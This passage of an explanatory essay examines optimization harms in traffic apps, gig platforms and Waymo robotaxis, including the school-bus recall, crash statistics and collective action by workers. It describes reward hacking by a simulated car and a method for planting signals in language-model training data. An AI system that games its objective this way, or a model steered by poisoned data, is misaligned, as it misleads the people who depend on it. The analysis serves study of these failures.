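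1. The car stops, or begins to stop, for a school bus with flashing lights.
2. The software concludes that the car may be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. To get out of the way, the car drives on while the stop arm is still out.

The obstruction rule existed before August, but Waymo says the rule caused this behaviour only after the new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed an update that prioritises waiting for the bus over clearing the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

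The August release is hard to confirm as the cause from incident counts, because schools also reopen around then and the cars begin to meet many more buses. Waymo's explanation rests on its engineers' analysis and may be incomplete. Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and any that happened before the release would have had another cause.

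### Violations after the repair

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until its cars obeyed the law. On 20 November, the district wrote that there had been five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. Waymo was still installing the software update for most of that period, so the cars involved may have had the old version. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo said that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

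Later cases are harder to attribute to the old software. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends improvements, describes that incident in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

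At about 7:55 a.m. an empty Waymo approached a bus from the opposite direction on a road with no central divider. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car had stopped correctly and its software was uncertain, but a person gave it the wrong answer, so no change to the obstruction rule would have prevented the failure. NHTSA's earlier definition of the system under investigation includes related systems both on and off the vehicle, so Waymo may also have to repair the tools that remote staff use.

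On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a completed recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the software fix. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on a little-known site that quotes the agency's document.

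Without the total and the dates, "most" is hard to interpret. Suppose there were 50 incidents, 20 in the two months before the fix was complete and 30 afterwards. If those 30 were spread over ten months, the monthly number fell from 10 to 3, and the fix helped a lot. If they all came within two months, the monthly number rose from 10 to 15. In either case, the fix did not eliminate the violations.

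Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for part of that period. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened on 22 September in the first case in Waymo's recall report.

### Distributional shift or a badly learned rule

The school-bus case is hard to call distributional shift in the usual sense, because the buses had not changed and flashing lights still meant that drivers had to stop. Baron reports that a co-chief executive of Waymo called the Atlanta incident an "edge case". Such encounters are uncommon per mile driven, but they are part of every school day for a child at a bus stop. If a robotaxi meets the bus there once a day and fails to wait 1% of the time, the chance of at least one violation in a 180-day school year is 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 84%.

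However, a shift did occur inside the software. The obstruction rule takes its input from the part of the system that predicts other road users' behaviour. When Waymo changed that part, the rule began to receive a different mix of predictions and took effect in situations where it had previously stayed inactive. This resembles covariate shift, except that a software update caused it rather than a change in road conditions. Waymo could look for such problems by replaying recorded school-bus encounters through each new release.

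The underlying rule was also wrong. Not obstructing a bus is normally a good proxy for driving considerately around it, but traffic must stay still while a bus lets children off. The rule had no exception for this, and the earlier predictions had apparently kept the omission from causing problems. Better predictions alone would have hidden the fault again, so Waymo was right to change the priority itself.

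The incidents of 2025 and 2026 therefore call for different fixes. Floods are rare, and Waymo can exclude them from the operating domain while it works on the software. The blackout was a familiar condition that occurred everywhere at once, and Waymo probably ran out of capacity to answer the cars' questions. Passing school buses is a persistent error in an everyday situation, and more of the same driving will not help unless someone identifies and corrects the mistake. The freeway closures are partly a rare condition and partly a persistent error, because each layout is new but cars kept entering closed lanes after two rounds of corrections.

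### Crash rates compared with human drivers

According to Potter, Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury, over miles driven without a human driver in the car. In December 2025, NPR reported earlier company figures of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The pedestrian figure matches a claim by Waymo's safety chief that such crashes were 12 times less frequent, which is a reduction of about 92%.

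The company produced all of these numbers itself. NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support its claim to be safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal records and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added cars. The rate can fall while crashes increase if mileage grows faster than the number of crashes. For example, 10 crashes in 5 million miles is a rate of 2 per million, while 30 crashes in 20 million miles is a rate of 1.5. The analysis does not compare Waymo with human drivers.

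Any comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates depends on which human drivers it uses. Crash rates differ between city streets and freeways, so a fair benchmark has to match the places, roads and times of day in which the robotaxis drive. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, while US rules require robotaxi companies to report theirs, so comparing reported minor crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is.

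Serious crashes are rare, which makes it hard to estimate how much Waymo reduces them. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 over the same distance and Waymo had 2, a reduction of 95%. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, though even the low end would be a large improvement. An average over past miles also mixes old software with new, and it may be a poor guide to safety on roads that Waymo has only recently added, such as freeways.

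These limits cast more doubt on the size of Waymo's advantage than on its existence. Moderate errors in the benchmark would not erase reductions of 82–95%, and the outside analyses support the same conclusion. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile is reasonably strong, although the exact percentages come from the company.

### A good average and an error near schoolchildren

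If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, crash statistics count the drive as safe. A persistent error can therefore put children at risk for months without changing the crash rate.

Even if the error caused crashes, the average could still look very good. The table shows invented numbers of injury crashes over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
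| Near stopped school buses | 1 | 3 |
| Everywhere else | 99 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

The robotaxis have 82% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but three times as many near school buses. If Waymo brought the number near school buses down to the human level, the overall reduction would rise only from 82% to 84%. A company that judged safety by the overall figure would therefore have little reason to fix this problem first, and the figure obscures the risk to children who are not the taxis' passengers.

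Waymo may still have been right to refuse to stop driving for more than eight hours of every school day. People would have made many of those trips in cars with human drivers, who have more injury crashes and also pass school buses, as five of them did on 12 January. If Waymo's average is as good as it claims, a long suspension could have led to more injuries overall. A narrower restriction would disrupt fewer trips. School buses follow planned routes, so Waymo could keep its cars away from particular stops at particular times, much as it excluded roads that were likely to flood.

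Choosing between these options requires knowing how often robotaxis and human drivers illegally pass a stopped school bus when they encounter one. Crash statistics do not include these rates. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses before it decided on the recall in December 2025. That month, NHTSA asked the company how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

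## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. Most companies do not publish what their software optimizes, so some proxies are inferred from how the service behaves.

| Case | Proxy | True objective | What changed | Who bore the harm or risk | Were they users? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway | Average speed | Short trips, little acceleration | Training made a parked ramp car normal | Passengers in the ramp car | Yes | Researchers |
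| Apps and residential streets | One driver's travel time | Less time lost, safe streets | App use spread | Residents, other drivers | Mostly no | Residents, town officials |
| Apps and closed roads | Predicted travel time | Safe arrival | Fires, floods, missing bridges | Drivers, people living on detours | Mostly yes | Police, drivers, local people |
| Ride-hailing | Probably completed trips and margin | Short waits, fair pay | Emergencies, log-offs, a new pay system | Passengers, drivers | Yes | Passengers, drivers, researchers |
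| Food delivery | On-time arrival | Prompt and safe delivery | Riders sped up and limits fell | Riders, pedestrians | Riders yes, pedestrians no | Riders, reporters |
| Location data | Recorded visits or trips | Service where people need it | Often nothing | Older, non-white and rural people | Often no | Researchers, Boston officials |
| Pedestrian detection | Average detection error | Seeing everyone in time | Lighting, or nothing | Children above all | No | Researchers |
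| Robotaxis | Unpublished, includes not blocking buses | Safe, considerate driving | Floods, road closures, a software update | Schoolchildren, road workers, passengers | Mostly no | Schools, television reporters, police |

People outside the company noticed the problem in most of these cases. This is partly a selection effect, because a fault that engineers catch before release rarely reaches the press. But non-users also have fewer ways to complain. A driver who gets a bad route can delete the app, but Overdorf and colleagues point out that Waze had no explicit channel for people who live on its routes and don't use it.

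### Three mechanisms

The system's own optimization helped create the unfamiliar conditions in the simulator, on residential streets and probably in food delivery. Earlier traffic records could not have shown a town filled with diverted cars, because the diversion had not happened yet.

Outside events caused the failures in the wildfire, Sydney siege and flooded-road cases. Conditions no longer matched the data the software had learned from or the situations its designers had planned for.

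The location data had gaps from the start, so a polling place with many older voters could look quieter than it was even if nothing changed. Pedestrian detection may partly have the same problem, if its training images contain too few children.

Some cases combine two mechanisms. When a fire empties a road, it also removes the phones that would have reported the road's condition. Bike-sharing data has gaps in poor neighbourhoods, and the operator's decisions about where to put bikes can preserve those gaps. Ride-hailing prices responded both to a siege that Uber did not cause and to driver log-offs that the pricing itself encouraged.

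Two causes of failure do not fit any of the three. One is Waymo's rule about not obstructing buses, which would have been wrong on any road. The other is children's small size in camera images.

The blocked ramp is the clearest example of reward hacking, because the score rose while the task failed. Food delivery also qualifies if the true objective includes safety, but if customers want only speed, they got it, and the injuries are side effects. Noise on residential streets, injuries to pedestrians hit by delivery riders, and village traffic from cars avoiding an open A9 are better described as externalities, because the people affected had no part in the exchange. Drivers' lower pay is neither reward hacking nor an externality in this strict sense, because drivers are parties to the exchange. Overdorf and colleagues use "externality" more broadly, to include reward hacking and distributional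 shift.

### Accident or incentive

Amodei and colleagues treat such failures as accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design, and sort them by where the design went wrong. A designer may choose the wrong objective, know the right one but find it impractical to check often, or have the right one but train the system on poor data.

Amodei and colleagues argue that the same general causes, such as goals that a system can observe only partly, make a good objective hard for anyone to choose. If so, bad objectives are more than individual designers' mistakes, and research on their causes could help many designers at once. The merging car supports this view, because a well-meaning designer could easily have chosen average speed as the objective, and nobody benefits from a car that never leaves the ramp.

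Overdorf and colleagues object that calling such failures "accidents" dismisses the possibility that the objective produces what its owner wants. They consider better design methods necessary but not sufficient. In their example, Uber could match passengers and drivers so that every group of drivers earns similar wages. If the company also optimizes the matching to keep wages low, every group will earn similarly low wages.

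Suppose a company can choose between two settings. The first earns it 10 and costs everyone else 6, for a total of 4. The second earns it 8 and benefits everyone else by 1, for a total of 9. A well-meaning company might choose the first because it misjudged the effect on other people, a mistake that better data would correct, but a company that counts only its own earnings will choose the first even with perfect data.

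Kulynych and colleagues make a related point using a distinction from software engineering. Requirements describe what should happen in the world, while a specification describes what the program should do. Engineers can meet the specification and still miss the requirements. They can also meet both when the requirements themselves are harmful, in which case testing will not reveal a fault.

A rough way to tell an accident from an incentive problem is to look at what a company does once it knows about the harm and has a workable fix. Waze closed roads in its app during the Los Angeles fires, which suggests the harm was accidental. The pedestrian detectors' failures also seem accidental, since no one has an obvious interest in software that fails to detect children. Waymo recalled its software three times, but it also refused to stop driving during school hours, a deliberate choice that it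 could defend on safety grounds.

Ride-hailing pay fits the incentive view better. Once Uber set fares and pay separately, it could increase its margin by paying drivers less, without any software malfunction. Delivery deadlines probably fit it too, because fast delivery helps sell the service, and some unrealistic time limits remained after Meituan promised extra time.

Residential traffic lies somewhere between the two. Designers may have left residents out of the objective by oversight, but competition now gives even a provider that means no harm a reason to keep it that way, because an app that avoids sending traffic through a village can lose drivers to one that doesn't.

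The test has limits, because a willing company may be unable to solve a hard problem, as Niantic's difficulties with rural players suggest, and a selfish one may fix a fault to keep its licence. The two views still call for different remedies. Better methods can help a company that wants to avoid the harm, but one that profits from it also needs a reason to use them.

### Changing the inputs from outside

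Where a provider lacks that reason, Kulynych and colleagues propose protective optimization technologies. The people affected can use these tools, without the provider's help, to change the data or surroundings that a system responds to. The tools may remove a harm, reduce it, move it somewhere less damaging or expose what the provider is doing.

The difficulty is that the system will optimize again after the change. Kulynych and colleagues therefore write the task as a problem with two levels:

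choose x′ to minimize the cost C(x → x′) and maximize the benefit B(θ*)

where θ* is the setting θ that maximizes U(x′, θ)

Here x stands for the inputs the system would normally receive, x′ for the altered inputs, and C for the cost of altering them. U is the provider's own gain, and θ* is the setting the provider will choose after seeing the altered inputs. B is the benefit of that setting as judged by the people affected. Those people have to plan for the provider's response, as Leonia would when choosing which streets to slow.

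The earlier delivery example shows why the second level matters. In that example, retraining settles on a limit of 24 minutes, although lawful deliveries average 32. If every rider obeys the law for one round, the next limit is 32. But retraining brings it back towards 24 when they return to their usual riding, so riders who protest without accounting for retraining gain almost nothing.

If a share p of riders always takes the lawful 32 minutes and the others still average 12 + θ/2 minutes under a limit of θ, the limit settles at (24 + 40p)/(1 + p) minutes.

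| Share riding lawfully | Settled limit | Lawful riders' average | Other riders' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.0 | – | 24.0 |
| 25% | 27.2 | 32.0 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 29.3 | 32.0 | 26.7 |
| 100% | 32.0 | 32.0 | – |

When half the riders take part, everyone gets more than 5 extra minutes. The riders who obey the law produce this improvement, but they now arrive 2.7 minutes late on average and incur the penalties, while the others benefit without taking part and arrive 2.7 minutes early.

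Kulynych and colleagues tested a tool of this kind on simulated bank lending, using 1,000 German loan records. They trained a model on 800 of them to predict who would repay. Then they calculated which extra loans volunteers should take out and repay so that the retrained model would wrongly refuse fewer applicants with little money in the bank. Ten extra loans prevented 9 wrongful refusals, or 7 when other new loans also entered the data.

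The tool moved part of the harm to the bank, because the retrained model also approved more people who would not repay. This effect increased sharply with the seventh loan. Kulynych and colleagues add that easier credit may not help the applicants, since expensive loans can leave poor people worse off in the long run. The experiment also assumes that the volunteers can see the bank's data and test retrained models, which real borrowers could rarely do.

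Gürses and colleagues raise more general objections to their own proposal. They accept that a protective tool can reproduce every harm on their list, including side effects and benefits for only a few. If optimization is the problem, they write, more of it may make matters worse. For example, some Pokémon Go players added false footpaths and parks to OpenStreetMap, a public map that the game used, so that more creatures would appear nearby. These entries could mislead anyone else who relies on the map.

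Providers can also neutralize a tool or expel its users. If several groups deploy competing tools, Kulynych and colleagues expect those with the most knowledge and resources to win, which would defeat the purpose of helping people with little power. Gürses and colleagues still think the tools can be justified when their aims are good and no other remedy would be less burdensome. They argue that businesses already manipulate search rankings, so such methods should not be available only to a privileged few.

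### How platforms respond

*Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on providers' responses from 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers at ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described couriers who faked their location, used duplicate accounts or refused orders in the hope of a higher fee. Some had placed fake orders with a restaurant's help, cancelled them after collection and shared the compensation the platform paid the restaurant.

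The platforms look for unusual patterns in their data, decide whether those patterns reflect fraud, gaming or protest, and then change the software. One manager's team checked whether a courier was at a restaurant by looking at whether the phone was on Wi-Fi or a mobile network and how strong the signal was. The managers did not expect to stop the workarounds completely. One of them said that when they stopped one method, "another door will open up".

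Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers may unintentionally strengthen the system that controls them, because they reveal gaps that platforms then close. The interviews ended in April 2024 and give only the managers' side. They show that platforms adapt, but not how long workers' gains last before the platforms respond.

Two accounts show that couriers' refusals of orders mattered to DoorDash, an American delivery company. According to the digital-rights group EFF, couriers used an app called Para to see customers' tips before accepting an order, and DoorDash changed how it handled its data to prevent this. KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike* reports the company's explanation that if it showed larger tips in full, many drivers would repeatedly decline deliveries.

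### The arithmetic of refusing together

In 2019 two DoorDash couriers started #DeclineNow, a campaign to refuse any order paying less than $7. They believed the app offered each refused order to another courier for slightly more pay. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign mathematically.

In the model, each order starts at $4 and goes to a randomly chosen idle driver. Each refusal adds 25 cents and triggers another random draw, so reaching $7 takes 12 refusals. Let q be the share of idle drivers who are taking part. A participant gets the order only if all 13 draws pick participants, which has probability q¹³. This probability is about 25% if q is 90%, and about 1 in 8,000 if q is 50%.

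Non-participants gain from the refusals. They earn an average of 25 cents extra per accepted order when q is 50%, and $1.14 extra when q is 90%.

When drivers are scarce, however, the only idle driver can keep refusing an order until the pay reaches $7, because nobody else can take it. If drivers make two deliveries an hour at a cost of $3.60 each, as Sigg and colleagues assume, a driver who holds out for $7 earns $6.80 an hour after costs, compared with $0.80 for one who accepts the first offer.

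Sigg and colleagues prove that in their model the average driver always gains, however many take part. But when there are too many drivers, participants can earn less than non-participants, which makes the campaign hard to sustain. They cite a large Asian city with 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs.

One proposal is for participants to work in shifts. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers take part and divide themselves into three shifts. Only 20 participants and 40 others then work at any one time, so drivers compete less for orders. But participants make up a third of the active drivers instead of 60%, so their refusals have less effect. In simulations, shifts helped most when the group of participants was large.

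#DeclineNow may also work better locally. When the simulated app offered each order only to drivers near the restaurant, participation was worthwhile with a smaller group. An interviewee in Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay* also thought the campaign could succeed, particularly in small areas.

The model assumes that orders keep arriving whatever they cost and that the platform never changes its rules. DoorDash's response to Para makes the second assumption doubtful. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the real campaign's online forum had 40,000 members and that some of them said they had raised pay, but that there was no reliable way to measure the campaign's effect.

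### Collective action against learned models

Workers may have more influence over a system that learns from their data than over one with fixed rules. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) conclude that very small groups can exert significant control over a platform's learning algorithm. Their experiments used language models trained on freelancers' résumés, and success grew rapidly with the share of workers taking part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*.

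A small group can succeed by planting a signal, which means teaching a model to associate an unusual feature with a result the group chooses. Suppose 100 of 100,000 freelancers put the same rare symbol in their résumés, and only 5 others use it. The group supplies just 0.1% of the data but about 95% of the examples with the symbol, so the model learns what the symbol means almost entirely from them. By the same logic, a few phones could have a large effect on the measured speed of traffic on a quiet street but hardly any on a motorway.

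Real campaigns often involve several groups with different aims. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first theory of this situation. It covers how the groups' sizes and the alignment of their goals affect the result. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adds limits on success that each group can calculate with partial knowledge of the others. The limits held for models trained on synthetic data and US Census data that the groups had altered.

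All of this work assumes that the platform trains on the altered data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) proposes a method for cases where it doesn't. Users pool a limited number of queries to build an imitation of the platform's model, then use it to find changes to their own inputs that will correct the platform's decisions. This might suit a system that classifies documents or images, but it is much less useful to a pedestrian because she cannot choose how a passing car photographs her.

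Coordinated action by users need not harm other users. In an experiment with music recommendations, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a coordinated strategy largely preserved other people's recommendations. It leaves an app for organizing the participants to future work. Transport is a harder setting, because when one person avoids a street or a delivery, somebody else often ends up with it.

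### What each repair leaves untouched

| Repair | Mechanism it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| A wider objective | Harm that the proxy omits | Missing data, sudden change, owners who reject the objective |
| Staying near known behaviour | Shift that optimization causes | Outside change, harm in the known behaviour |
| Training for the worst-served group | Averages that hide a group | Unrecorded people, unlabelled groups, a bad objective |
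| Better coverage | Missing people and places | A bad objective, later changes |
| Abstaining | Unfamiliar conditions that the system recognizes | Confident mistakes, harm from stopping |
| Regulation | Owners' incentives | Technical faults, rules that nobody enforces |
| Outside pressure | Harm that owners ignore | Harm that moves elsewhere, people who cannot organize |

A wider objective could combine several measures. Amodei and colleagues suggest using different proxies for the same goal and, for example, counting only the lowest score. An objective that combined average speed with the longest wait on the ramp would have penalized the parked car. Amodei and colleagues also warn that some behaviour can score well on every proxy without serving the goal. In ride-hailing, adding drivers can improve both waiting times and completed trips while each driver earns less.

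A company can also use an accurate but hard-to-collect measure on a small sample and an easier proxy the rest of the time. For example, a delivery company could check a random 1% of trips for traffic violations and allow more time on routes where violations are common. Punishing the riders instead would leave the deadlines as tight as before.

Staying near known behaviour helps only if that behaviour was acceptable, as ordinary driving was in the merging experiment. A delivery platform that stayed close to what its riders do now would preserve their speeding.

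Better data can make a bad objective more harmful. If a company wants to pay each driver the least he will accept, more detailed records help it do so. Coverage and worst-group training are therefore most useful where the system's owner already wants the right result, as with pedestrian detection.

A system that abstains needs something safe to do instead. Amodei and colleagues suggest asking a person or switching to a cautious policy, but note that there may be no time to ask. During San Francisco's blackout, waiting for an answer was itself a hazard. If Waymo's explanation is right, abstaining would not have prevented the first school-bus violations, because the software had determined that the car should move.

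Regulation can make the harmful setting less profitable. In the earlier example, a charge of more than 2 on the first setting would make the second the better choice for the company. Overdorf and colleagues want providers to take responsibility for such harms through stricter design practices, regulation, taxation and democratic governance, and they offer protective tools for when providers do not.

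Companies sometimes change without being legally required to. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied Lyft's decision to guarantee drivers' earnings and disclose more about their pay. It reports gains across the system and suggests that such guarantees may be a workable substitute for a legal minimum wage. The researchers are still refining part of their method for estimating what would have happened without the change. This is evidence that better terms for drivers can also benefit a platform, but a platform can end a voluntary guarantee whenever it chooses.
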